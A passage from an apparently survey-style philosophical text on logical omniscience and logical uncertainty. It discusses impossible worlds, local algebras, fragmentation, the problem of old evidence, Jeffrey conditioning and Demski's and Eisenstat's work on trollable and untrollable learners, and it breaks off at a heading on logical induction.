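Some philosophers let impossible worlds violate classical logic but require them to obey a weaker one. A probability function built on the weaker logic can permit credences that the standard axioms forbid. *Paraconsistent and paracomplete probabilities* surveys several such functions. In Weatherson's intuitionistic version, a contradiction still has probability 0, but the probabilities of A and not-A can add up to less than 1. This allows someone with little evidence either way to have low credence in both. Paraconsistent versions allow positive credence in a contradiction.

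First-degree entailment combines the two ideas. It is a four-valued logic designed for a computer that collects reports from unreliable sources. The computer marks a sentence "both" if one source affirms it and another denies it, and "none" if no source mentions it. Dominik Klein and colleagues assign each sentence four probabilities, which measure pure belief, pure disbelief, conflict and uncertainty.

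But such probabilities still require people to be certain of the weaker logic's theorems and to respect its entailments, and Skipper and Bjerring point out that people aren't omniscient about weaker logics either. The logic in *Paracomplete Probabilities*, for example, gives up "A or not-A" but keeps all the classical laws that don't involve negation, including Peirce's law, so Pettigrew's logic student would still have to be certain of Peirce's law before filling in the truth table. First-degree entailment has no theorems, since every sentence could be marked "none", but it does have entailments, and chains of them can be as long as we like.

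These logics also seem to describe a different kind of doubt from the pupil's, since she doesn't suspect that 91 might be neither prime nor composite. *Paraconsistent and paracomplete probabilities* uses an operator to mark sentences that behave classically. It gives mathematical conjectures as a paradigm case, since even when we don't know whether a conjecture is true, we know that it is either true or false and not both.

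Low credences in both A and not-A made sense for bets that may never be settled. But the pupil knows that a short calculation would settle a bet on whether 91 is prime, so a credence of 0.4 that it is and 0.3 that it isn't would expose her to the usual Dutch book.

### Reasoning as a change of worlds

Skipper and Bjerring count any incomplete or inconsistent set of sentences as an impossible world. On their account, an agent's logical competence lies in what it can do next, rather than in what it believes at a given moment.

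They measure an agent's resources by a number n of reasoning steps. A set of sentences n-entails A if the agent can derive A from it with at most n applications of the available rules. In the pupil's case, the times tables and addition 3-entail "7 × 13 = 91", and that sentence 2-entails "91 is not prime" (given what "prime" means). But deriving "91 is not prime" from the tables takes five steps, so an agent limited to three could complete either derivation but not the two combined. The collapse argument depends on joining short derivations into long ones, and a fixed number of steps limits how far an agent can do this.

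When the agent reasons, each impossible world gains some of the sentences that follow from it within n steps, and keeps its old probability. Skipper and Bjerring prove that:

- if A n-entails B, some n-step piece of reasoning brings the credence in B at least up to the agent's original credence in A;
- if A is provable in n steps, some n-step piece of reasoning makes the agent certain of A.

The pupil can therefore become certain in five steps that 91 is not prime. Until she takes those steps, she may keep a credence of 7/8 that it is prime.

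If worlds need not meet logical requirements, the usual definition of conditional probability, P(A and B)/P(B), no longer makes sense, because "A and B" can fail to be true in a world where A and B are both true. Skipper and Bjerring replace the numerator with the total probability of the worlds in which A is true and B is true, and Bayes's theorem still follows. Conjunctions also remain connected to their parts through derivation. If A and B can each be derived in a world within n steps, then "A and B" can be derived within n + 1, at least in the sense of the possible expansions that Skipper and Bjerring define.

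The framework also has a gap, because worlds gain sentences through reasoning but never lose any. After the five steps in the example, every world contains "91 is not prime", but worlds with a total probability of 7/8 still contain "91 is prime". The pupil's credences in the two sentences are now 1 and 7/8, so she would pay $8 for a ticket that pays $8 if 91 is not prime, and $7 for a ticket that pays $8 if it is. Only one ticket can pay, so she would lose $7. To avoid this, she needs a further rule that discards any world found to contain a contradiction and rescales the probabilities of the rest. If the worlds without "91 is prime" contain no contradiction, they then get all the probability, and her credence in "91 is prime" falls to 0.

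Even with this rule, the framework requires very little of the pupil before she reasons. She could begin with a credence of 0.9 in each of "91 is prime" and "91 is not prime" by giving enough probability to worlds that contain both. Dogramaci's complaint that such norms constrain nobody therefore applies here too. Ellery Eells had raised a similar complaint against Hacking.

Francesco Berto and Mark Jago raised a related worry, that the framework describes what agents can infer but not what they should. Skipper and Bjerring reply that if "ought" implies "can", an account of what agents can do at least limits what we may require of them. They also doubt that a formal theory should tell people which inferences to make, and cite Harman's point about clutter. Harman's point is a good reason not to require every inference, but a weaker defence of a pupil who has just bought a ticket and could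 check it in five steps.

In the blog post *Logical omniscience*, Schwarz (2026) doubts that impossible worlds describe the mistake. He imagines making a chess move that lets his opponent checkmate him in two. If he had given some credence to an impossible situation in which the move was safe, he asks, what would that situation be like? Would the opponent be unable to move the bishop, or would the bishop's move be no threat? He finds no plausible answer. Similarly, if asked whether 70 + 21 might be something other than 91, the pupil would say no.

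Skipper and Bjerring can reply that their worlds are sets of sentences, which may be incomplete. A world can contain "91 is prime" and the times tables without containing anything about 7 × 13. The pupil then doesn't have to imagine that any particular step fails. But such a world is closer to a record of how far she has reasoned than to a way things might be, and Schwarz's main point is that her problem is accessing information she already has.

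### Local algebras

Instead of adding worlds, we can reduce the number of sentences. In his 2004 paper *Reasoning with Limited Resources and Assigning Probabilities to Arithmetical Statements*, Gaifman proposed probabilities that are local to a limited set of sentences. The agent works with an algebra built from the sentences that matter for the problem, and only those logical connections count that the agent's limited deductive resources can establish. (Daniel Garber had restricted the agent's language for a similar purpose in 1983.)

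For the pupil, the algebra might contain just "91 is prime" and "7 divides 91". Since she has ruled out 2, 3 and 5 as divisors, she knows that exactly one of the two is true. The algebra therefore has two cells, one for each sentence, which serve as states. If she gives the first a probability of 7/8, she has to give the second 1/8, and the ordinary axioms hold. She can't give 0.9 to each, as she could with unrestricted impossible worlds.

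Suppose we add "7 × 13 = 91" to the algebra, together with its proof from the times tables and the fact that it implies "7 divides 91". The cell in which 91 is prime disappears, and the probability of "91 is prime" drops from 7/8 to 0. The right credence therefore depends on which sentences and proofs we include in the algebra. Gaifman accepted that subjective probabilities shift with context in this way, but we still need to explain which context the pupil should be in when she buys the ticket.

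Restricting the sentences doesn't remove omniscience if the agent must still recognise every logical relation among their combinations. Eells made this objection to Garber's restricted languages, which are closed under "and", "or" and "not", so that even a small vocabulary generates extremely complex logical truths. Ten logically independent sentences can be true or false in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways, which gives 2¹⁰²⁴ combinations that are not equivalent to each other. An agent with limited resources must therefore either keep to a few sentences or leave out some of their combinations. Skipper and Bjerring add that a restricted language seems to be the wrong diagnosis. The pupil has all the words she needs to state that 7 × 13 = 91 but lacks the reasoning to establish it.

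Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane raised a difficulty about payoffs. In de Finetti's theory, a bet pays a definite amount in each state. For the ticket on "91 is prime" we can stipulate the amounts, $8 in one cell and nothing in the other. But suppose a ticket pays $1 for each divisor of 91. It pays $2 if 91 is prime, since its only divisors are then 1 and 91. If 7 divides 91, the cell doesn't determine the payoff, because the algebra contains nothing about how many other divisors there are (the full list is 1, 7, 13 and 91). We could add sentences about the number of divisors, but another ticket might then need still more. We can't find the payoff by examining the cell in which 91 is prime, as we could with a state in which a coin shows tails, because arithmetic rules out any state in which 91 is prime.

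They also raised the case of someone who knows that the seventh decimal of pi is 6 but doesn't know that the sixth is 2. If we draw the boundary of the algebra at a certain amount of calculation, we can't easily describe this person, because the usual ways of calculating the seventh decimal produce the sixth first. Similarly, someone might remember that 7 × 11 × 13 = 1,001 and never have noticed that 7 × 13 = 91. What people know of mathematics depends on what they have been taught or happened to look up, and not just on how hard it is to work out.

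We can still write down a local algebra for this person by treating the seventh digit as given and the sixth as open, so the case is an objection to deriving the algebra from a general limit on resources. An algebra chosen by hand to fit whatever the person knows describes them accurately, but it no longer explains why they may be uncertain about one digit and not the other.

### Different credences for different choices

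The pupil soon answers "91" when asked what 7 × 13 is, but says "probably" when asked whether 91 is prime. David Lewis and Robert Stalnaker suggested in the 1980s that a person's beliefs can be divided into fragments, which guide different actions. Elga and Rayo (2021) turn this idea into a decision theory in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*. They represent one state of mind by a family of credence functions, each tied to a "choice condition", a circumstance in which the agent has to choose.

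On this view, the pupil has one credence function for questions about whether 91 is prime and another for questions about 7 × 13. The first gives "91 is prime" a probability of 7/8, although the second makes her certain of a fact that refutes it. Elga and Rayo limit how the functions can vary by assuming a form of local coherence, which guarantees that new batches of "obvious" logical information become available as the agent's attention shifts. When the pupil turns to the number 7, the obvious facts about its multiples become available to her, including some that didn't affect her earlier credence.

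This gives a different reply to the collapse argument. Every step from the times tables to "91 is not prime" may be obvious to the pupil when she attends to it, but she doesn't attend to all the steps at once, so no single credence function has to respect the entire chain. Under this theory, she can therefore be uncertain about long derivations, but ignoring an obvious fact about the question she is considering is still a failure.

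Elga and Rayo apply expected utility to the choice of what to attend to next, much as Pettigrew used Good's theorem to value a calculation. For example, if the ticket costs $6, trying 7 before buying it is worth 75 cents to the pupil, because it gives her a 1/8 chance of saving $6. Trying it takes a few seconds. On their theory, rationality often requires trains of thought that make a state of mind more unified, but it doesn't require ordinary people to be logically omniscient. Skipper and Bjerring's framework gives the pupil no such reason to continue.

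An agent with several credence functions can lose money on bets. A bookmaker could sell the pupil the ticket for $7, ask her what 7 × 13 is, and buy the ticket back for almost nothing once she has seen the connection. The bookmaker doesn't need to know any arithmetic that the pupil doesn't. The loss is more embarrassing than a loss on the googolth digit of pi would be, because she already had the information and could have used it with almost no effort.

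Schwarz finds fragmentation more promising than impossible worlds, but still too crude. He observes that people can usually combine two or three facts and act on the result, but fail with seven or eight. The fragmentation models he knows of don't account for this. *Fragmentation and Representation Processing* also distinguishes two explanations of limited access, one based on the division of beliefs into fragments and the other on how people process representations.

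Schwarz describes the problem as one of retrieving information in the format a task requires from a store that holds it in many formats. Retrieval can fail because the store is poorly indexed or because converting between formats is too hard. For example, the pupil's times tables are good for finding a product from its factors but bad for finding factors from a product, much as a telephone directory sorted by name is little help in finding out whose number you have. Schwarz isn't sure that such failures have a simple general model, since they may depend on how a particular mind stores information. If they do, a theory of rational credence can't predict what information the pupil can access, though it can take this as given.

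### Ignorance of what a sentence means

The standard theory could account for the pupil's uncertainty without any new worlds if that uncertainty were about language. Schwarz gives the example of someone who knows that it is warmer than 10 degrees Celsius but says "I don't know if it's warmer than 50 degrees Fahrenheit". The two temperatures are the same, so the person knows the fact in question but doesn't know which temperature "50 degrees Fahrenheit" refers to.

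The same can happen with necessary truths. Someone who has never learned the word "dodecahedron" may say they don't know whether a dodecahedron has 12 faces. They don't know what the word means, which is a contingent fact. There are consistent worlds in which English speakers use "dodecahedron" for a solid with 20 faces, and the person can spread their credence over these worlds and the actual one without violating any axiom. We can treat a bet on the question as a bet that the sentence is true, so its payoff in each world depends on what the sentence means there.

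This explanation would work for a pupil who didn't know what "prime" meant, but ours does. She also knows that "91" stands for nine tens and one. Together with some arithmetic, these facts about language imply that the sentence "91 is prime" is false. If she is coherent and certain of the facts about language, she must therefore be certain that the sentence is false. On this explanation, she could be uncertain only if she doubted the meaning of one of the words, and she doesn't.

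Schwarz recognises that many cases are of this harder kind. He describes explaining to his ten-year-old daughter why a number is divisible by 3 exactly when the sum of its digits is. A two-digit number with digits a and b is 10a + b, which equals 9a + (a + b). Since 3 always divides 9a, dividing the number by 3 leaves the same remainder as dividing a + b by 3. A pupil might have used this rule to exclude 3 as a factor of 91, whose digits add up to 10. According to Schwarz, his daughter already knew everything he told her, including what the words meant. His explanation helped her make that knowledge explicit.

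So the appeal to language removes some apparent counterexamples to logical omniscience, but it doesn't help with long calculations in familiar notation. It doesn't help with the googolth digit of pi, for example, because Savage's bettor already understands the question.

### Repeating the reasoning task

Another proposal keeps the possibilities consistent by taking them to be the outcomes of a repeatable reasoning task. A coin that lands the same way whenever we toss it in exactly the same conditions is no more random than a digit of pi. We reach a probability of 1/2 for heads by considering many tosses that we can't tell apart. Similarly, we can consider all the digits of pi about which we know equally little, and use the proportion that are odd as the probability that any one of them is odd.

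This is where the pupil's 7/8 came from. Her task is to take a two-digit number that isn't divisible by 2, 3 or 5 and find out whether it is prime. The task has 24 possible outcomes, all consistent, and the number is prime in 21 of them. The bets also pay in ordinary money. If she pays $7 for a ticket on each of the 24 numbers, and each ticket pays $8 if its number is prime, she spends $168 and gets back 21 × $8 = $168.

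The task is hard to choose. Six of the 24 numbers end in 1, and five of those six are prime, which suggests a credence of 5/6 for 91. Only 91 and 97 are above 90, which suggests 1/2. Under the proposal, she should ignore information that doesn't change her answer, but these facts do change it. If she uses everything she knows about 91, including both of its digits, the only number left is 91 itself, and the proportion of primes is 0. She would need a reason to stop before that point. MacFie had the same problem when choosing a class of questions for his betting prices.

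If the probabilities range over repetitions of the task, she is also certain of general laws, even ones she doesn't know. Suppose she had never learned that a composite number below 100 has a prime factor below 10, and wondered whether she also had to try 11. The law holds for all 24 numbers, so it has probability 1 in this model. To represent her doubt, we would need a second task, such as judging rules of arithmetic that look equally plausible to her, and it is much harder to say which rules belong in that class. For a famous conjecture about all even numbers, there may be no natural class.

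Where a suitable task exists, though, the pupil can learn arithmetic by the standard rule of conditioning. When she tries 7 and finds that it divides 91, she can condition on the fact that 7 divides the number in front of her. This leaves only 49, 77 and 91 of the 24 numbers. None of them is prime, so her credence in "91 is prime" drops from 7/8 to 0.

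## Is learning a proof a case of Bayesian updating?

The pupil could condition on "7 divides 91" because it was news to her. But scientists sometimes become more confident in a theory because of a fact they have known for years. In 1980 the philosopher Clark Glymour argued that Bayesian theory can't explain this, and the orbit of Mercury became the standard example. By 1915, astronomers had known for more than half a century that the point where Mercury comes closest to the Sun moves slightly faster than Newton's theory predicts. That year Einstein derived the extra movement from general relativity, his new theory of gravity, and physicists took this as strong support for the theory.

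Let H be general relativity and E the extra movement. Everyone was already certain of E in 1915, so P(E) = 1 and P(H and E) = P(H). Conditioning on E therefore gives

P(H and E)/P(E) = P(H)/1 = P(H),

and the credence in H stays where it was. Philosophers call this the problem of old evidence.

In 1915, Einstein learned that general relativity (H) entails the already known advance of Mercury's perihelion (E). Garber, in *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory* (1983), argued that the problem of old evidence comes from assuming logical omniscience. A logically omniscient physicist knows everything a theory entails as soon as he thinks of it, so his first credence in H already takes Mercury into account. Einstein had to discover the entailment later. Garber agreed that old evidence adds no support if someone built the theory to fit it and knew from the start that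 it would. Assuming omniscience therefore causes problems even for people who care only about empirical science. Garber also thought it no more irrational not to know the smallest prime above one million than not to know how many volumes the Library of Congress holds.

### Entailment as a sentence of its own

Garber considered two ways to represent Einstein's discovery. In the first, a physicist who learns that H entails E raises P(E|H) to 1 and adjusts his other credences until they are coherent again. Many adjustments would work, and some raise P(H) while others lower it. In the case of Mercury he has nothing to adjust, because someone who is certain of E already has P(E|H) = 1.

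Garber therefore chose the second way, conditioning on the sentence "H entails E". This works only if the physicist starts with a credence below 1 in that sentence, even though it is a logical truth. To allow this, Garber treats "H entails E" as an atomic sentence, so its internal structure plays no role in applying the axioms. He compares Bayesian theory to a hand-held calculator used for one problem at a time, rather than a robot that commands the whole language of science. The user enters a few sentences and his credences in them, and only he needs to know what the sentences mean.

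Write X for "H entails E". Coherence over the combinations of H, E and X leaves the credence in X open. Garber adds one condition to connect X with its meaning:

P(H and X and E) = P(H and X).

This is a version of modus ponens, since anyone certain of both H and X must be certain of E. Garber gives an example in which E has probability 1 and the other credences are as follows.

| | H is true | H is false |
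|---|---|---|
| H entails E | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| H does not entail E | 0.1 | 0.5 |

The physicist's initial credence in H is 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4. When he learns X, only the top row remains, and his credence rises to 0.3/0.4 = 0.75. Garber proved that examples like this exist for any starting credences in H and X strictly between 0 and 1, provided that H and E have no simple truth-functional connection.

The physicist must still be certain of every truth-functional tautology in his small language. If A entails B by truth tables alone, he must be certain of "if A then B", although he may doubt the atomic sentence "A entails B". Garber defends this by distinguishing truth from validity. A person can be sure that a conditional is true without being sure that its form guarantees its truth. Eells finds it odd that the physicist must recognise one entailment at once but may be ignorant of another with the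 same form. Howson (2017), in *Putting on the Garber Style?*, calls this "selective blindness".

### Does the new sentence mean "entails"?

Modus ponens is a weak condition. Van Fraassen (1988) points out in *The problem of old evidence* that the conjunction "H and E" also satisfies it, because anyone certain of H and of "H and E" is certain of E. For X to mean "H entails E", we would also expect it to satisfy some version of conditional proof, the rule that lets us assert "H entails E" once we have derived E from assuming H.

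Van Fraassen tries to state this rule for credences. Roughly, if E is certain given H in every state of opinion in some relevant class, then a person should be certain of X. Suppose the class contains the states the physicist could reach from his present state by conditioning. He is already certain of E, and conditioning preserves certainty, so E is certain given H in all of them. He therefore has to be certain of X before Einstein does any work, which is the same problem as before.

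We could instead choose a class that includes states in which E is in doubt, such as the opinions physicists would have held if they had never heard about Mercury's orbit. Howson once proposed to solve the whole problem this way, by asking how much E would raise the credence in H for someone who didn't yet know E. But it is hard to say what those opinions would have been. Van Fraassen observes that astronomers could have missed the movement of Mercury only if the previous century of science had gone very differently, in which case we can't assume that anyone would have been ready for Einstein. Eells adds that knowing E might once have saved the physicist's life, so without that knowledge he would be dead and have no opinions.

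Garber can answer that X gets its meaning outside the calculator. The physicist knows what "entails" means, so he knows when to enter X as something he has learned. Conditional proof then belongs to his reasoning about whether X is true and doesn't have to be a constraint on his credences. This reply preserves the interpretation of X, but it makes Garber's theorem less impressive, since the theorem would also hold for sentences that have nothing to do with logic.

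### When does a derivation raise confidence?

Garber proved only that learning X can raise the credence in H. If we change the table to 0.1 and 0.3 in the top row and 0.3 and 0.3 in the bottom row, the credence in H still starts at 0.4, but learning X lowers it to 0.25. If the physicist instead knows that H entails E but isn't yet certain of E, learning E always raises the credence in H, because P(H|E) = P(H)/P(E), which is greater than P(H).

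Several philosophers have looked for plausible conditions that guarantee P(H|X) > P(H). Richard Jeffrey added the sentence Y, "H entails not-E", and assumed that learning "X or Y" leaves H at least as probable as before. Since E is certain, H and Y can't both be true, so H can be true alongside "X or Y" only if X is true. Learning X therefore makes H more probable than learning only "X or Y" would, which gives P(H|X) > P(H).

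Jan Sprenger objected to the assumption. He argued that definite predictions make a theory well worth investigating but not more likely to be true, and that a bold theory tends to be less probable because it excludes more possibilities. John Earman offered two replacements for the assumption. The first is that H is more probable if it entails E than if it entails neither E nor not-E, which comes close to assuming the conclusion. The second is that the physicist knows in advance that H entails either E or not-E, but scientists often don't know this.

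Stephan Hartmann and Branden Fitelson changed the sentences in 2015. In their version, X means that H adequately explains E, and Y means that H's best competitor does. They assume that:

- H is more probable if it alone explains E than if neither theory does;
- H is more probable if it alone explains E than if only the competitor does;
- H is more probable if both explain E than if only the competitor does;
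- H is at least as probable if both explain E as if neither does.

It follows that learning X raises the credence in H. Eva and Hartmann (2019), in *On the Origins of Old Evidence*, find these conditions far more plausible than the earlier ones but still insufficient, because they allow H to become less probable when we learn that H explains E and its competitor doesn't. For example, suppose a physicist assigns probability 0.7 to H and its competitor both explaining E, and 0.1 to each of the other three cases. His credence in H is 0.9 if both explain E, 0.5 if only H does, and 0.4 in the other two cases. All four conditions hold, but his credence in H falls from 0.76 to 0.5 if he learns that H alone explains E. Eva and Hartmann propose that old evidence supports H when we become more confident that H is the only way to account for it. *Inductive explanation and Garber-style solutions to the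 problem of old evidence* also rejects Hartmann and Fitelson's solution, and a related one by Sprenger, as unsound or under-motivated.

Howson thinks that all these repairs address the wrong question. "H entails E" is a statement of arithmetic, because we can code sentences and proofs as numbers, and he finds it bizarre that a truth of arithmetic should confirm a theory of gravity. He agrees with Einstein and other physicists that Mercury's orbit confirmed general relativity. Discovering the entailment made people more confident in the theory, but he points out that a drug could do the same without being evidence for anything. He thinks E supports H because E is expected if H is true and very unlikely given the only rival theory. He calculates this with probabilities that measure how far one statement supports another, in the tradition of Jaynes, so E need not have probability 1 just because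 everybody knows it.

This seems right about what the evidence for general relativity is. But Howson's calculation starts from the fact that H entails E, so nobody could have done it before 1915. A physicist who had to bet on general relativity the day before Einstein finished still needed a credence that allowed for both possibilities, that H entails E and that it doesn't. Garber's X represents what this physicist was unsure of, even if X is a poor account of what confirms the theory.

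### Why condition at all?

Garber lets the physicist move from 0.4 to 0.75 by conditioning. Hacking pointed out in 1967 that the probability axioms don't require this, because they only relate credences held at the same time. P(H|X) is a ratio of two credences from before the discovery, and the physicist could adopt any other coherent credences afterward.

David Lewis supplied a separate argument in the 1970s. Suppose the physicist in Garber's example plans to move to 0.5 instead of 0.75 if he learns X. Before he finds out, a bookmaker sells him two tickets at prices he considers fair:

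- for $6, a ticket that pays $8 if H is true, with a full refund if H turns out not to entail E;
- for 80 cents, a ticket that pays $2 if H entails E.

If H entails E, he collects $2 on the second ticket. His credence in H is now 0.5, so he sells the first ticket back for $4. He has paid $6.80 and received $6. If H doesn't entail E, he gets his $6 back and the second ticket is worthless. Either way he loses 80 cents.

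The bookmaker needs to know the physicist's plan but doesn't need to know any physics or logic. This makes the argument stronger than the Dutch book against a bettor who is unsure of the googolth digit of pi, because that bookmaker first has to calculate the digit. But the argument applies only to someone who has a plan. If a physicist has never considered what he would do after learning X, the bookmaker has nothing to exploit in advance. Mathematicians are often in this position, because a proof can establish a connection that nobody had thought of.

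### Learning that removes possibilities

Pettigrew extends Lewis's argument to cases in which a person has no sentence for what they learn. In his theory, people learn by ruling out personally possible worlds, whether they look through a telescope or fill in a truth table. Someone might have credences in H, E and X without yet realising what X means. To learn its meaning, she has to rule out the world in which H and X are true and E is false, but none of her three sentences expresses this. She could form the sentence "H and X and not-E", but she would then have to learn how it relates to its parts, which would raise the same problem.

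Pettigrew also needs sentences like Garber's. Suppose the physicist's worlds specified only whether H and E are true. The obvious way to represent the discovery that H entails E would be to rule out the world where H is true and E is false. But he already gives that world no weight because he is certain of E, so ruling it out wouldn't change his credences.

One rule, which Pettigrew calls superconditionalization, covers both kinds of learning. If a person's credences satisfy his norm, she can assign weights to the worlds so that her credence in each sentence is the weighted average of its truth values. When she learns something, she drops the worlds she has ruled out and scales up the remaining weights to add up to 1. In his example, a person knows that C is the disjunction "A or B" and has credences of 1/4 in A, 2/3 in B and 3/4 in C. She is about to find out whether A and B are both true.

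| World | Weight now | Weight after learning that A and B are not both true |
|---|---|---|
| A and B are true | 2/12 | 0 |
| Only A is true | 1/12 | 1/10 |
| Only B is true | 6/12 | 6/10 |
| Neither is true | 3/12 | 3/10 |

If they are not both true, her credences become 1/10 in A, 3/5 in B and 7/10 in C. If they are both true, all three become 1.

Pettigrew justifies the rule with two arguments, both of which concern the person's present credences together with her plan. He proves that a bookmaker can guarantee a profit from bets made before and after she learns if and only if her plan breaks the rule. He also adds up the inaccuracy of her credences before and after learning, and proves that some other combination of credences and plan has a lower total in every personally possible world if and only if her plan breaks the rule. He can't use the familiar arguments that conditioning maximises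 expected benefit or expected accuracy, because they require a credence in every world and she has credences in only three sentences.

In the example, her three credences allow only one set of weights. Other credences can allow several, and the rule then permits more than one plan for updating. Suppose someone has a credence of 1/2 in each of two sentences, A and B, and hasn't assigned a credence to any combination of them. She then learns that they are not both false. If she had given each of the four worlds a weight of 1/4, her credence in A rises to 2/3. If she had put all the weight on the worlds where A and B have the same truth value, it rises to 1. Other weights can give any value from 1/2 to 1, and all of these plans satisfy Pettigrew's rule. The rule narrows this range once she has opinions about how A and B are related, but people who haven't yet noticed a logical connection may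 have no such opinions.

### Proofs that might contain a mistake

Pettigrew's learners only remove worlds. But a mathematician who accepts a proof may later find a gap in it and need to bring back the worlds in which the theorem is false. Conditioning can't do this either, because once P(X) is 1, conditioning on further evidence leaves it at 1.

Jeffrey rejected the assumption that learning ends in certainty. The philosopher C. I. Lewis had held that nothing can be probable unless something is certain. Jeffrey answered that it is "probabilities all the way down", and he proposed a rule for evidence that changes the credence in X without making it certain:

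new P(H) = P(H|X) × new P(X) + P(H|not-X) × new P(not-X),

where the conditional credences on the right are the old ones. In Garber's example these are 0.75 and 1/6. Suppose the physicist checks the derivation once and raises his credence in X from 0.4 to 0.95. His credence in H becomes about 0.72. If a colleague then finds a gap and his credence in X drops to 0.2, his credence in H falls to about 0.28. He can go on revising in both directions.

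Jeffrey's rule still assumes that the conditional credences stay the same, which philosophers call rigidity. According to *Radical probabilism and Bayesian conditioning*, Jeffrey denied that this condition always holds. He also denied that there is an ideal, unbiased starting point for learning about the world. He called his position radical probabilism. As *Radical Probabilism* explains, it keeps the probability laws for credences at any one time but drops the requirement that every change be a Bayesian update.

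Yablo (2026) argues in *Fine-Grained Evidence* that non-rigid changes are preferable when we learn that something is true and also change our views about how it is true. Proofs often have this effect. For example, a mathematician may think that if one conjecture is true, a similar one has an even chance of being true. She then reads a proof of the first that uses only features the two share. Her credence in the second, given the first, should now be much higher than 1/2.

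A defender of conditioning can reply that the reasoner learned not only that the first conjecture is true but also that it has this particular proof, and that she should condition on that. Van Fraassen showed that, under certain conditions, we can treat any change by Jeffrey's rule as conditioning on a proposition in which the person had no earlier credence. But if we may choose the proposition afterwards to fit the change, requiring people to condition rules out very little. Van Fraassen mocks a stubborn Bayesian who insists that every rational change must be conditioning on something, without knowing what.

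Demski thinks radical probabilism offers more or less the same insight as logical induction, in which credences change like market prices.

### Steering a learner with true theorems

A learner who always updates by conditioning, and sees only correct proofs, may still never settle on a stable opinion. Demski showed this in *All Mathematicians are Trollable*, where a "troll" chooses which theorems to prove to the learner.

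Let A be a sentence that nobody has proved or refuted, and B another sentence. The learner has a credence of 1/2 in each and treats them as independent, so each of the four combinations of truth values gets 1/4. The troll proves that A implies B, which rules out the case where A is true and B is false. A is true in only one of the three remaining cases, which are equally likely, so the credence in A falls to 1/3. If C and D are also independent sentences with credence 1/2, proofs of "A implies C" and "A implies D" lower the credence in A to 1/5 and then 1/9. After ten such proofs it is 1/1,025, although none of them refutes A.

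In general, the proof keeps all the cases where A is false and only a share P(B|A) of those where A is true. This multiplies the odds of A against not-A by P(B|A), so the odds halve if P(B|A) is 1/2. To raise the credence in A, the troll proves consequences of not-A instead. Three such proofs bring the credence from 1/9 back to 1/2, and three more raise it to 8/9.

This kind of update is often sensible. Set theorists used the axiom of choice to prove that one can divide a ball into finitely many pieces and reassemble them into two balls of the original size. Someone who finds this hard to believe has some reason to become less confident in the axiom. But the troll can always find another suitable consequence.

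A modified version of the program K from the discussion of computability shows why. Let K compute the learner's credence in "K prints 0", given A, to within 0.01, and print 1 if the result is at least 0.5 and 0 otherwise. If K prints 0, then "K prints 0" is a theorem, and the learner's credence in it, given A, is below 0.51. If K prints 1, then "K does not print 0" is a theorem, and the learner's credence in it, given A, is at most 0.51. In both cases the troll can use the theorem as B, and since B is a theorem, so is "A implies B". After the update, the troll writes a new K for the new credences.

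The argument applies to any learner whose credences are computable, respect truth-functional logic and give no theorem a probability of 0. Full coherence relative to Peano arithmetic would block it, but no computable credences are fully coherent in this sense. If A is undecidable, the troll can push its probability up and down forever. Even if A is decidable, the troll can make the learner almost certain of the wrong answer until someone proves or disproves A.

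The troll succeeds by withholding information. If he had proved B instead of "A implies B", the learner in the first example would have ruled out both cases in which B is false and kept a credence of 1/2 in A. Someone who reads a proof of "A implies B" line by line might well notice that it establishes B without using A. The learner also ignores how the troll chooses his theorems. A person who is shown only blue balls from a ball pit should draw different conclusions depending on whether someone picked them at random or looked for blue ones. Similarly, a learner who expects the troll to present evidence against A could discount it. *All Mathematicians are Trollable* discusses this reply but reports no good way to model it.

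Even without an adversary, a mathematician has a similar problem, because she has to decide what to prove next. If she looks mainly for consequences of A, she may persuade herself not to believe it. One reader suggested alternating between consequences of A and of not-A, which might keep her credence within a limited range, but then her credence depends on how she organises her search as well as on what she has found.

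Demski had favoured conditioning because an agent that updates another way would want to reprogram itself to condition. He considered the result concerning but not fatal. It means that a learner may have to choose between an update rule it would endorse in advance and credences that converge.

### Eisenstat's prior

*An Untrollable Mathematician* (2018) describes a computable prior, found by Sam Eisenstat, that avoids this choice at least in part. As with Demski's random theories, the construction draws sentences from a fixed distribution μ that gives each sentence a positive probability. But it checks only for truth-functional contradictions, and a program can always complete that check.

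The new approach treats the sequence as the order in which the learner observes facts, including theorems. When the learner sees a proof of S as the fifth item, it conditions on "the fifth observation is S", not just on S. It then expects the sixth observation to be another draw from μ, excluding sentences that contradict the first five.

Unless the list already refutes A, the next draw is A itself with probability at least μ(A), so the learner's credence in A never falls below μ(A). Likewise, the credence never rises above 1 − μ(not-A) unless the list already proves A. If A and not-A each have a weight of 0.1, the credence stays between 0.1 and 0.9 however many proofs the troll selects.

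A simplified case containing only A, not-A and the consequences the troll can use shows how the limit works. Suppose that A and not-A each have a weight of 0.1, and that the negations of all the consequences have a total weight of 0.1. Once the troll has proved that A implies each consequence, drawing A makes A true, while drawing not-A or the negation of any consequence makes it false. The draws that make A false have a total weight of at most 0.2, so the probability of A is at least 0.1/0.3 = 1/3. Under ordinary conditioning, the probability reaches 1/3 after a single proof and keeps falling. Here, the troll's later consequences have less and less weight, because all the weights have to add up to 1.

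The credence that Eisenstat's learner assigns to each sentence also converges to a limit, which depends on which sentences nature eventually announces but not on their order. If these include all the theorems of Peano arithmetic, the limiting credences are coherent relative to Peano arithmetic. At every finite stage, a program can compute the credences to any precision, so the learner is a computable Bayesian.

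This benefit comes with several drawbacks. Since the weights add up to 1, at most ten sentences can have a weight of 0.1 or more, and at most a hundred can have 0.01 or more. A reader of *An Untrollable Mathematician Illustrated* pointed out that for any fixed margin, the bounds protect only finitely many sentences, and the troll may still be able to push the probabilities of all the others almost to 0 and almost to 1. This looks especially arbitrary when only a few statements in a family of similar ones, such as the instances of one general law, have useful bounds.

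The learner also starts with very little logic. It checks only for truth-functional contradictions, so it can assign a substantial probability to a sentence that a short argument using "every" and "some" would refute, until it learns of the refutation.

Finally, it never learns anything about how nature, or a troll, chooses the announcements. After a hundred theorems that all count against A, it still expects the next one to come from μ. For the same reason, it seems unable to learn from a million known digits of pi that about one digit in ten is a 7. *Further Progress on a Bayesian Version of Logical Uncertainty* takes the next step by drawing programs that print whole sequences of sentences, so the learner can give certain patterns a positive probability. *An Untrollable Mathematician Illustrated* still calls logical induction, which is untrollable but not exactly Bayesian, the gold standard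 for logical uncertainty.

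## What does logical induction keep of probability theory, and what does it drop?

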